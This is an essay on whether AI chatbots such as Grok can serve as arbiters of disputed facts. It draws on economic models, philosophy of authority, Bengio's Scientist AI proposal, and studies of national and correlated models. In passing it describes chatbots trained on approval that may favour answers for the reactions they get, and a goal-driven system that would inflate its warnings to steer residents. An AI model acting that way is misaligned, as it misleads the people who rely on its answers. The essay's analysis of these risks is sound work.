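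- The aggregator's reading of the population is *m*(t) = α₁*p*₁(t) + α₂*p*₂(t) + … + αₙ*p*ₙ(t). The training weights α add up to 1 and represent how heavily each person's beliefs count in the training data.
- Its next output is *a*(t+1) = ρ*a*(t) + (1 − ρ)*m*(t). The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its old output that it keeps. A low ρ means fast updating.
- Each person's next belief is *p*ᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (the average of what person *i* hears from others) + βᵢ*a*(t). The number βᵢ is how much that person relies on the aggregator.

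Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same belief. The economists define the learning gap as the distance between that belief and the plain average of all the initial evidence, which is the best estimate anyone could make from that evidence.

Suppose three people estimate the size of a crowd, in thousands, at 12, 9 and 9. They all listen to each other equally, so without an aggregator they settle at the true average, 10, and the learning gap is zero. Now add an aggregator with training weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, perhaps because the first person posts far more than the other two. Everyone's reliance on it is 0.5, and ρ is 0.5.

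| Round | The three people | The aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 9, 9 | |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 10.7, 10.7, 10.7 | 10.7 |

The aggregator's first reading is 0.8 × 12 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 9, or 11.4. In the next round, each person moves halfway from 10 towards 11.4 and the aggregator moves halfway from 11.4 towards 10, so they all stop at 10.7. The learning gap is now 0.7. The first person's share of influence over the shared belief has risen from 33% to 57%, although nobody lied and no new evidence arrived.

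This example shows only the effect of reweighting people's views. The three people were already pooling their evidence perfectly, so the aggregator could at best do no harm. With different numbers, it helps. If everyone had given the first person half of their attention, the group would have settled at 10.5 without the aggregator, and an aggregator with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would have brought them to 10.05.

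Fast updating gives a better result in the crowd example, so that example doesn't show that fast updating is dangerous either. With ρ at 0.1 the three settle at 10.5, and with ρ at 0.9 they settle at about 11.2, because a slow aggregator retains its skewed first reading for longer.

For the result about speed, Acemoglu and colleagues split the population into a majority and a minority, each of which talks mostly among itself. Even without AI, this gives the majority's evidence more influence than its numbers justify. The designer of an aggregator could try to correct this through the training weights, but she doesn't know exactly how divided the society is or how much each group will rely on her system. So the economists look for weights that shrink the learning gap across a range of divisions and at every level of reliance. They prove that a range of weights passes this test if the aggregator's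 updating speed, ρ, is below a threshold, and that no such range exists if it is above.

Putting numbers into their formula shows why. Let the majority be two-thirds of the population, let people be ten times as likely to connect within their own group as across groups, and let the aggregator weight each group by its size. Ideally the majority's evidence would have 66.7% of the influence on the final belief. Without an aggregator it has 77.8%. With one, the majority's influence depends on who uses it:

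| | Majority relies heavily (β = 0.9), minority little (0.1) | Minority relies heavily (0.9), majority little (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | 54.9% | 83.2% |
| Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | 63.4% | 73.6% |

In both cases, the fast aggregator leaves society further from the ideal than having no aggregator would, while the slow one leaves it closer. The fast aggregator errs in opposite directions in the two cases, so changing the weights to fix one would worsen the other. Members of a group that mostly ignores the aggregator continue to influence mainly each other, and their beliefs barely move. A fast aggregator takes in those beliefs again each round and passes them on to the other group. A slow one stays close to its first reading, which was fair in this example.

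That also explains the opposite result for the crowd. Slow updating preserves the first reading, which helps only if that reading was representative. The theorem is therefore of little use to a company whose training data are lopsided to begin with. When both groups rely on the aggregator equally and the majority is twice the minority's size, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes learning worse than it would be without AI. At low levels of reliance, favouring the minority instead helps only when the division between the groups is moderate.

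### One global aggregator or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues then add a second topic and let each group have first-hand evidence about only one of them. Hospital staff might know how full the wards are, while factory workers know about layoffs. A local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none. Replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

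This is because a global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, even though it gives each topic its own answer. Weights that favour hospital staff improve learning about the wards but worsen it about the layoffs. In the model, the learning gaps on the two topics always add up to the same total under a global aggregator, so narrowing one gap widens the other by the same amount.

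The result is also easiest to resist here. A real AI system can weight its sources differently on different subjects. If it gives more weight to nurses on hospital wards and to factory workers on layoffs, it amounts to several local aggregators inside one product, and the theorem is not an argument against it. Someone would have to know which groups are well informed about which subjects, but the model already assumes that knowledge for its local aggregators.

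Other assumptions limit what the model can establish about AI arbiters. The aggregator has no evidence of its own, so it can only change how much influence people's existing beliefs have. No evidence arrives after the start, so nobody in the model can do what PolitiFact did when it settled the question of the Los Angeles photographs by tracing them to the newspaper that had published them. People also keep relying on the aggregator to the same degree however badly it performs. An AI system that searches for new evidence, and whose users leave when it fails, could do much better than the model's aggregator. However, Grok's use of posts by X users looks uncomfortably like the model's fast aggregator.

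The economists leave competition between several global aggregators to future research, so their result about local aggregators is not evidence that people would be better off with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok than with only one of them. All three might train on the same population with similar weights, and so bias the shared belief in the same direction. The model also leaves out knowledge collapse, the lasting loss that follows when people stop doing the work that produces knowledge. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar have modelled that separately with another colleague.

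### Replies on behalf of a single arbiter

A defender of deference can accept all the mathematics and still object that people don't use rival judges the way it assumes. Few people would ask five systems and count the votes, and many would choose the system they like. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time consults five systems that are each right 80% of the time, and she keeps her own answer unless all five disagree with it. If all the errors are independent, she ends up right about 80% of the time. She would have done better to believe the single arbiter that is right 90% of the time, and whenever she keeps a wrong answer, at least one system has agreed with it.

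This reply is strong for individual users but weaker for a whole society, because a few people who compare answers can protect many who don't. For example, a reporter who sees two systems disagree about a video has a reason to ring the café where somebody filmed it. This protection only works if people can compare systems and reporters still have jobs.

Three rival teams and a red team also take longer than one adviser, and during a flood or a riot a prompt answer that is probably right may be more useful than a better one next week. To allow for this, Koppl suggests that his rules for SAGE might apply only after the first meeting of an emergency, or after a week or a month. Most disputed facts do not arise in emergencies, but people tend to ask Grok about a video within hours of its appearance, before anyone has done much independent checking.

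The defender's best reply is that Mill's argument requires openness to challenge, not several judges. He thought our best-supported beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". A single arbiter could issue that invitation by showing its evidence, publishing its record of errors, and correcting itself when someone proved it wrong. On this view, an accurate arbiter that most people consult is no more objectionable than a good encyclopedia, as long as readers can get its mistakes corrected. This reply limits the case against a single arbiter to epistemic monopolies, where rivals cannot effectively challenge the answers.

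Letting people object to an arbiter's rulings does little good if the arbiter also rules on the objections. Whatever led a system to its first answer, such as a gap in its training data or an instruction from its owner, is likely to affect its review as well. Appeals work better when someone with different sources and incentives hears them, which in effect requires a rival arbiter. Grokipedia's members already face this problem, since Grok must approve any correction to its own errors.

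## Whether a system without beliefs or aims can hold authority

The arguments for deferring to a better judge and for keeping several judges both depend on an AI system being a judge of some kind, which some philosophers and computer scientists deny. On their view, Grok had no opinion about where Newsom's photographs came from and could not vouch for its answer, so the people who cited its verdict were not citing anyone's judgement.

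### Why some deny that AI systems are authorities

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine start from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities and character of the person who has it. On this account, besides getting things right, an expert has to understand her subject and use abilities of her own. They argue that AI systems do neither, so high accuracy doesn't make them experts or oblige anyone to believe them.

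The paper argues that if a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows when her software tends to fail would presumably qualify, but someone who pastes a Grok reply under a governor's post would not. IBME's *New Publication*, an announcement of the paper by a Zurich institute for biomedical ethics, also allows that AI can hold "weak authority in certain contexts".

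Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, base their denial on how a language model produces text. They describe the way it predicts one word after another as a random walk through a network of words. The walk distinguishes continuations only by how likely they are, not by whether they are true, so the same process produces both true and false answers. In their view, giving the model documents to search makes it more convincing but no more knowledgeable.

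They also argue that a person can notice that she doesn't know something and hold off judging, whereas a model's "I'm not sure" is just another likely string of words. They call the result "Epistemia", in which plausible wording takes the place of checking and the reader feels she knows something without having judged it. They say this happens even when the answers are accurate, so making models more accurate wouldn't refute their argument.

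The random walk describes how a model produces words, but not what it computes to assign their probabilities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that current models probably represent what is true, because this helps them predict text. But he doesn't trust their answers, since developers train them to imitate and please people. If he is right, a model may contain something like a judgement, but its answers may not reflect it.

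Other critics focus more on who is responsible for the output. Sparrow (2025) argues in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues, against Hauswald, that a model can't be an epistemic authority if it can't take responsibility.

This seems too strong as a claim about belief. An automatic tide gauge that has matched the water level for ten years provides good evidence even if its maker has gone bankrupt. Responsibility matters more after a mistake. A newspaper that misdates a photograph can print a correction, and its editor has a reason to be more careful next time. When Grok said the soldiers were in Afghanistan, the only people who had put their names to the claim were the users who repeated it.

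### The functional reply

Defenders of AI authority judge a source by what it does for the people who rely on it. As Lange explains, belief-based accounts require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons for them. Functionalist accounts such as Hauswald's require only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Under a functionalist account, an imaging system that misses fewer tumours than doctors could be an authority without believing anything.

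Lange also finds it so plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities that he would rather give up belief-based accounts of authority than conclude that systems without beliefs can't be authorities. This won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his intuition, and "serve as" is ambiguous. It can mean that people do well to believe a system, as doctors do with an imaging system that has a proven record, or only that people do believe it, as they did with Grok in June 2025.

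Lange borrows Jäger's definition, on which an authority must be "able, and prepared, to help" you reach the truth. A functionalist can read being prepared to help, which sounds like a state of mind, as a fact about how somebody has set the system up. Even then, a chatbot whose owner has instructed it to favour certain answers doesn't meet the condition on those questions, however much information it holds.

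Majszak and Sartori argue that an AI system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert, categories that people usually keep apart. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can be asked to justify its output, and its reply sounds like an expert's. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes passing on truths reliably from understanding why they are true. A functionalist requires an authority only to pass on truths reliably.

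### Deserving deference, receiving it, and ruling

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "authority" for three things. The first is being better placed to know, and the second is being recognised as better placed. These two are the conditions for epistemic authority, and *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere*, by Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues, also distinguishes them. The third is the authority of an official in law or sport, whose ruling counts because a rule gives it effect.

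The track-record argument implies that a source can deserve deference without beliefs or aims. Aims matter indirectly, because people use them to predict whether a source will stay reliable. A doctor who wants to keep her patients alive will probably be as careful tomorrow as she is today. With a machine, people have to rely on repeated testing and on what they know about its owner, who can change it overnight.

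Only the people who defer need agency, so a system with no aims can still receive deference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest how it can attract that deference. Listeners commonly treat fluency and confidence as signs of knowledge, and in a mock-trial study they cite, jurors judged confident witnesses more credible and more expert. A language model can write fluently and confidently even when its evidence is poor.

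A rule can make a ruling final even if its source is neither reliable nor trusted. For example, two football captains accept the result of a coin toss even though neither thinks it is evidence of who should kick off.

### The scorer and the line judge

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained this kind of finality in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In answer to sceptics who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is, he described a game that people at first play without an official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves as honestly as they can, and sometimes they disagree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final.

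Hart thought that a scorer's rulings are final but not infallible, so the score is not simply whatever the scorer says it is. The scorer applies the same rule the players did, and can misapply it. A mistaken ruling still stands, but anyone watching can correctly say that it was wrong.

Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't make a mistake. An ordinary game can survive occasional bad rulings. But if the scorer keeps ignoring the scoring rule and the players accept it, they eventually end up playing scorer's discretion. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that judges make some law where existing rules run out, but denied that this reduces their work to scorer's discretion.

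People would be playing scorer's discretion with facts if they came to use "true" to mean "Grok confirmed it". The users who argued with Grok about the soldiers were not doing that, because they assumed it could be wrong. An arbiter of facts also has less power than a scorer in one respect, since a scorer's wrong ruling still changes the score, and perhaps who wins, while no ruling can change where somebody took a photograph. A rule can make the arbiter's ruling final only for what people do next, such as removing a post or paying out a bet.

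Tennis has given this kind of finality to machines. Major tournaments began using Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from camera footage, in 2006 so that players could challenge human calls. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calls, which players can't challenge. The system's calls are final even though it has no beliefs about the ball and no preference about where it lands.

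That July, operators mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of Centre Court during a match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova. Kartal hit a shot long, the system made no call, and the umpire ordered the players to replay the point. The club later apologised. Spectators could see that the ball was out, just as Hart's spectators can see that a scorer is wrong. People also had authority over the system, since the umpire could stop play and the club could fix the fault.

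The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes two parts of an umpire's authority. Umpires once had a better view and a better-trained eye than the crowd, and they had the power to make a ball count as out by calling it out. Television replays took away much of the first advantage but left umpires the power to rule. In 2008 Collins and Robert Evans criticised the way Hawk-Eye displayed its results. Its makers then put its average error at 3.6 millimetres, but the animation showed a crisp mark with no margin of error. In the 2007 Wimbledon final it had shown a shot of Rafael Nadal's touching the line by about a millimetre, which is less than the average error. A chatbot that answers "false" without giving a probability has the same fault of leaving out the uncertainty.

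Giving a decision to a machine can also change the rule. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), an essay in a Harvard law journal, notes that shared practices and unwritten principles operate alongside baseball's clear-cut rules. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players appeal an umpire's ball and strike calls to a tracking system. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a volume of space above home plate that depends on the batter's stance. For the tracking system, the league uses a flat rectangle whose top and bottom depend only on the batter's height. The system therefore applies a slightly different rule very accurately. A platform that automated its verdicts might similarly replace "is this misleading?" with a question that is easier to score.

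Language models have little of this formal power so far. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the decision. The review is a safeguard only if arbitrators are willing to change the drafts.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, also need binding answers to factual questions. When users of the betting site Polymarket dispute an outcome, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on it. In July 2025 the voters ruled that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit, although several news outlets had called his outfit a suit. Bettors had traded more than $200 million on the question. The vote settled the bets, but people kept arguing about whether the outfit was a suit. Grokipedia's review of suggested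 edits is a clearer case of a language model making binding decisions, though much less depends on it.

### A judge designed to have no goals

Those who deny that AI systems are authorities tend to treat the lack of aims as a defect in a judge, but Bengio wants to build a system without aims. His non-profit, LawZero, is working on a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability that a statement is true.

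*The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson, Bengio and colleagues, breaks agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence (the ability to learn and reason). The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

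LawZero would first change the training data. The system would learn from a record that a particular source had claimed "the Earth is flat", instead of from the sentence alone. It would then have to explain why the source had made the claim, which includes estimating whether it is true. If people flooded the internet with such posts, an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat them unless its developers corrected it, whereas this one would learn more about the people who post them. That would be useful in an arbiter, which might otherwise repeat a widespread claim, as Grok did when its replies about MSNBC's footage repeated an accusation that was going around on X.

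The second change is "consequence invariance", which means that nothing in training depends on a prediction's effects. Training on human preferences can lead today's chatbots to favour answers for the reactions they get. The Scientist AI would get no such feedback in training.

Its answers could still affect the world. Bengio gives the example of an election forecast from a system that people trust so much that they vote for whoever it names. Suppose a candidate's real chance of winning becomes whatever probability the system publishes. Every forecast would then be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. But if forecasts are scored by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09, while a forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25. If developers rewarded the system for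 good future scores, it would therefore lean towards forecasts that made the result more certain, whichever candidate they favoured.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the system only conditional questions during training, such as how likely the candidate would be to win if the published forecast were 10%. Each question has one right answer, but a person or another rule must still choose which forecast to publish. The researchers acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these questions remains an open problem. This problem arises when the system judges whether a bank is about to fail, because depositors may act on its verdict. It mostly doesn't arise in disputes about the past, such as where a photograph came from, because no answer can change what happened.

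People would also keep control of what the system learns from. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would decide which whole databases count as verified. These would mainly contain mathematical proofs, the outputs of computer programs and scientific observations. On politics and history, the system would have to infer the truth mostly from what people have said. Wiblin asked whether habits learned from mathematics would carry over to such subjects. Bengio expects the system to report low confidence if they don't. Nobody can know whether it will until LawZero has built and tested such a system.

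Bengio hopes for guarantees against harm that an AI system does of its own accord, but he doesn't claim that his design would prevent people from misusing it. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI. He would like a coalition of governments to share control of the most advanced systems, so that no single company or government controls them. Fornasiere and colleagues expect to restrict access to the Scientist AI, though they think a safe public version is feasible. A goal-free arbiter with restricted access could still become an epistemic monopoly if outsiders couldn't check its answers.

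Critics also doubt that a system can learn much about causes if it can't run experiments. Two things that always occur together may have a common cause, and more records of them occurring together won't show whether they do. One reply is that a system can start from reasonable assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio answers that a good predictor can estimate which experiment would be most informative, and an agent built on top of it can run the experiment safely.

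He does plan to build such an agent. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and choose accordingly. The predictor's lack of goals may therefore not extend to the product that people eventually use.

### An oracle that everyone obeys

AI researchers use the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. Some argue that an oracle is no safer than an agent once people act on everything it tells them. If you ask it what code to load into a robot and always load what it gives you, its output controls the robot. If you ask how to cure cancer, the answer may be a plan that includes building an agent.

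Others reply that agents are dangerous because of how they select their outputs. A system with the goal of emptying a town before a flood has a reason to double its warnings if residents learn to discount them by half. An oracle that puts the chance of a flood at 20% will report 20% whether residents leave or stay, and their obedience doesn't give it a preference about where they go.

This reply seems right about aims, and it suggests testing whether a system's answer changes when the facts stay the same but the audience will do something different with the answer. (Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment, because the audience's response is one of the facts.) Today's chatbots may fail this test, since developers train them partly on human approval.

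But the test doesn't measure power. In Fornasiere and colleagues' terms, a public that always obeys an oracle gives it enormous affordances even though it has no goals. Other people then decide how that power is used. If towns evacuate whenever the oracle's estimate passes 20%, whoever chose that threshold, or which towns to ask about, has more power over the residents than the oracle does.

A system of this kind might reasonably be called "quasi-authoritative", because people treat its verdicts as settling a matter but it can't take responsibility for them. A well-tested line-calling system deserves that deference, though Grok did not deserve it on the photographs. In either case, someone else has to answer for the errors, as Wimbledon's organisers did when their system failed. When a chatbot's verdict on X is wrong, the company and the user who posted it can each blame the other.

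## Whether the systems are one voice or many

The arguments for deferring to an arbiter, and those against relying on just one, are mostly about a single system that everybody consults. In practice people can choose among dozens, whose owners answer to different governments, markets and political camps. On the fourth view, the danger comes from this variety. A country can tolerate an official answer that is slightly wrong, because people know what they are arguing against. It may do worse with several sets of answers, each trusted by people who dismiss the others as propaganda.

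This worry assumes that the systems give different answers. Some researchers have found that they do, but others have found them so alike that they make the same mistakes.

### A model for every government

Asmolov (2026) makes the fullest version of the case in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*. He starts from "AI sovereignty", the idea that a state should control the development, data and cultural orientation of AI within its borders. Governments with very different politics want this. European policymakers have taken up the idea, and the BRICS group of emerging economies called for national models in declarations in 2024 and 2025. Asmolov thinks this leads to "epistemic sovereignty", the authority to define what counts as knowledge within a political community. Once each country's fact-checkers rely on that country's model, he expects the systems to produce "incompatible truths",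 leaving citizens with no common baseline to argue from.

Human fact-checkers already work this way in wartime. The Russian state-backed project "War on Fakes" uses the language of fact-checking to endorse claims that suit the government and dismiss the rest. The head of the state news agency TASS has said that a Russian-sponsored fact-checking network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats the claim as a statement of intent, not as proof that such a system works.

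Asmolov's evidence about the models themselves comes largely from journalists. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, often replies that sensitive Chinese political topics are beyond its scope. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor the war in Ukraine. There are also signs that Russian models avoid Chinese domestic politics and that Chinese models avoid Russian politics. Asmolov admits that the evidence is partial, and this mutual avoidance may be limited. The news site Meduza described DeepSeek as "fairly straightforward about the war in Ukraine" in the headline of an investigation he cites.

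*When chatbots become ‘answer engines’* (Mehmeti, 2026), a study from Kosovo, compared national systems more methodically. Mehmeti's team gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alice, a Russian chatbot, 100 standard prompts about Kosovo's independence, the wars of the 1990s, and disputed territories such as Crimea and Cyprus. They entered each prompt in a new chat, checked the answers for accuracy and compared their wording. Most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best, and often phrased their answers very similarly. Alice differed in wording and emphasis, and had the most refusals, evasions and "ideological deviations".

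ChatGPT and DeepSeek responded similarly even though China doesn't recognise Kosovo, which counts against the idea that each model simply repeats its government's line. Alice fits that idea better, but it differed partly by not answering, which leaves the dispute open rather than settling it the other way, as a system generating "incompatible truths" would have to do.

A refusal matters more if the user has nowhere else to ask. According to Asmolov, the Russian government has begun drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If it passes, users in Russia could face something close to an epistemic monopoly, even though many arbiters compete in the world as a whole.

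### Reference works for one side

Rival arbiters can also appear within one country. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta compares Wikipedia with two alternatives that appeal to the American right. She argues that people used to fight over which stories appeared in search results, and now fight over which sources an answer engine uses.

One alternative is Grokipedia, which launched with 855,279 articles. DiResta reports an analysis of its citations by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis at Cornell Tech. They found 34 citations of the conspiracy site InfoWars, which Wikipedia never cites, and 42 of the white nationalist forum Stormfront. Those numbers are tiny for an encyclopedia of that size. The broader pattern is more telling:

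| Articles on controversial topics | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a source Wikipedia's editors call "generally unreliable" | 85.3% | 53% |
| Cite a source they have blacklisted | nearly 22% | 2.0% |

The table relies on Wikipedia's own list of bad sources, which Grokipedia's supporters reject, so it can show that the two encyclopedias differ but not which is right. The same analysis found that most of Grokipedia copies Wikipedia or paraphrases it lightly. The two differ mainly on controversial subjects, such as whether vaccines cause autism, where DiResta says Grokipedia gives prominent space to people whose papers have been retracted. Grokipedia's entry on DiResta also falsely claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets, and the error stayed up for about two weeks after she reported it.

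The other alternative is the answer engine on Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, which runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity. In a few hours of testing, DiResta got answers that repeatedly cited Just the News, Fox, The Epoch Times and The Washington Times, and cited a mainstream outlet only once. Yet when she asked whether the 2020 election was stolen from Trump, it answered no. She attributes this to the articles it drew on, in which Fox grudgingly acknowledged that the election wasn't stolen. The engine's narrow sources didn't lead to a partisan answer in this case because they conceded the point, but they wouldn't protect it against an error that all four outlets shared.

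### One model, different answers

Fragmentation can occur without rival companies, because the same chatbot can give people different answers depending on the language they use. In January 2026 the Policy Genome project published a test of six chatbots on seven questions tied to Russian propaganda, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged. It found that the language of the question affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation (Euronews, 2026).

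A system's answers can also depend on the user's location. Mehmeti's team asked three sensitive questions from six Balkan countries, always in English. ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers stayed fairly stable, but Alice replied in Russian in some countries, refused to answer in others, and sometimes mixed languages within one reply.

Sycophancy may be a more common cause, since a question that reveals the user's view can pull the answer towards that view. *Talking Points*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, gives some indirect evidence. Its researchers put 300 queries to chatbots in five languages. Some were neutral, such as how European states support Ukrainian refugees, and others were "malicious", such as a supposed journalist's request for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in just over 10% of answers to neutral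 queries and almost a quarter of answers to malicious ones. This shows that a loaded question changes the evidence a user sees. It doesn't show that the chatbot's verdict changes, because a request for sources about a plot will naturally turn up pages that allege one, and an answer can cite a page without endorsing it.

Personalisation could add to this, because many chatbots can now remember earlier conversations. Most tests are poorly suited to detecting the effect. ISD used new accounts so that search history wouldn't affect its results, and Mehmeti's team opened a new chat for every prompt. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the researchers measured how chatbots answer users with no history. If a system gave each user the answer they already favoured on one disputed question in five, two neighbours who disagreed would both have their views confirmed on those questions,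 while a researcher using neutral prompts and new accounts would find the model's answers consistent.

### Shared mistakes about facts

The strongest evidence that the systems are alike comes from their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

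| | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline. A class of students would also pick the same wrong answers more often than random guessing would produce, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

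The more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that better models will correct each other. On Helm, having the same developer raised the rate of shared wrong answers by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about five. On Hugging Face, however, a shared developer or underlying architecture mattered more than accuracy.

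Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first may likewise be told that a mistake is correct because both chatbots make it.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with independent errors. If they choose wrong options at random, 2.0% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on Helm, the figure is 3.6%. If they also tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 10% of questions instead of 4%, it rises to 7.9%. Agreement is still good evidence, but a user who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of about four.

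The leaderboard questions have known answers, and few people argue about them. The measure also doesn't carry over directly to true-or-false claims, because two systems that both get such a claim wrong must give the same verdict. The relevant figure for these claims is how often both systems get the same ones wrong.

### Sameness in what gets mentioned

Other researchers have studied the breadth of what models write. Of these studies, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to examining everyday factual answers. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, many of them figures and events from 12 countries, and broke the responses into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated an effective number of distinct claims for each model and topic. Four claims that appear equally often count as 4, but if one makes up 85%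 of the total and the others 5% each, they count as about 1.8.

On this measure, diversity has risen substantially over three years, contrary to much of the recent pessimism. But every system was less diverse than the top 40 pages of a Google search. Giving a model search results increased diversity, though less for some countries than for the United States. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. On subjects tied to a particular country, the models' knowledge from training resembled English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition.

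The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a lower score isn't necessarily worse. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that a system can be accurate and still narrow. When they asked models ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they got Euclid's every time, although mathematicians know at least 200. Variety is undesirable in a verdict on whether a photograph is genuine, because only one answer is true, but variety in the evidence and explanations behind the verdict could still be useful because it gives readers more to check.

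*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how similar different models' responses are, and the one least concerned with facts. It gave more than 70 models 100 prompts with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. It converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Among the 25 models it reports in detail, the average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most responses to the time prompt compared time to a river.

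In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used responses from 43 of those models to measure how similarity software scores pairs of different ideas. The software rates a river metaphor and a thief metaphor as fairly similar because both answer the same prompt in a similar style. Such pairs typically scored about 0.7, roughly the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. A smaller effect remains, because ordinary pairs of responses scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

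Rivers appeared in 90% of the metaphors for time, but people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often people do so when given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, then dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of the "human" responses.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) put 64 versions of a question about the best solution to climate change to 29 model variants and sorted the answers into 48 topics to see which ideas were left out. For eight families of models, they compared a version trained only to continue text with versions trained further to answer questions. After the further training, renewable energy came up far more often. In the larger models, the odds of a mention were about 45 times higher, enough to raise a topic from 10% of answers to 83%. Changes to the economic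 or political system came up much less often. A smaller test on homelessness found more mentions of universal basic income and fewer of landlord reform.

These results concern emphasis and opinion. A model that never mentions economic reform hasn't given a verdict on any disputed fact, and "best" is partly a matter of values. Emphasis may still affect which facts people think to dispute, as Peter and colleagues suggest when they compare models to newspapers that set the political agenda. They note that their prompts contained no information about the user, so their study can't detect personalisation either.

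### Why systems converge and where they split

Good systems agree partly because they are accurate. If two of them are right about when a war began, they will give the same date.

Shared mistakes and omissions have other causes. Developers train on much the same public text, including Wikipedia, and even Grokipedia consists mostly of Wikipedia's content. They also use similar methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and the eight model families in the climate study narrowed in similar directions during that step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also learn from text that other models wrote, but they can't confirm this because companies keep training details private.

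Searching for sources can make AI systems' answers more alike or less alike. The Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation put 675 queries to five AI systems in Germany. According to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, the systems drew on a narrow range of sources overall, but ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries made more use of government and civil society pages. Two systems with nearly identical training could therefore give different accounts of the same news story. Laws and owners' instructions can add to the differences by putting a subject off limits or favouring one kind of source.

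Two AI systems can agree on most questions but disagree on a few that matter a great deal, and their average agreement rate would hide this. Suppose they agree on 95 questions out of 100. If ten of the 100 are politically charged and all five disagreements are among those ten, the systems disagree on half of the politically charged questions.

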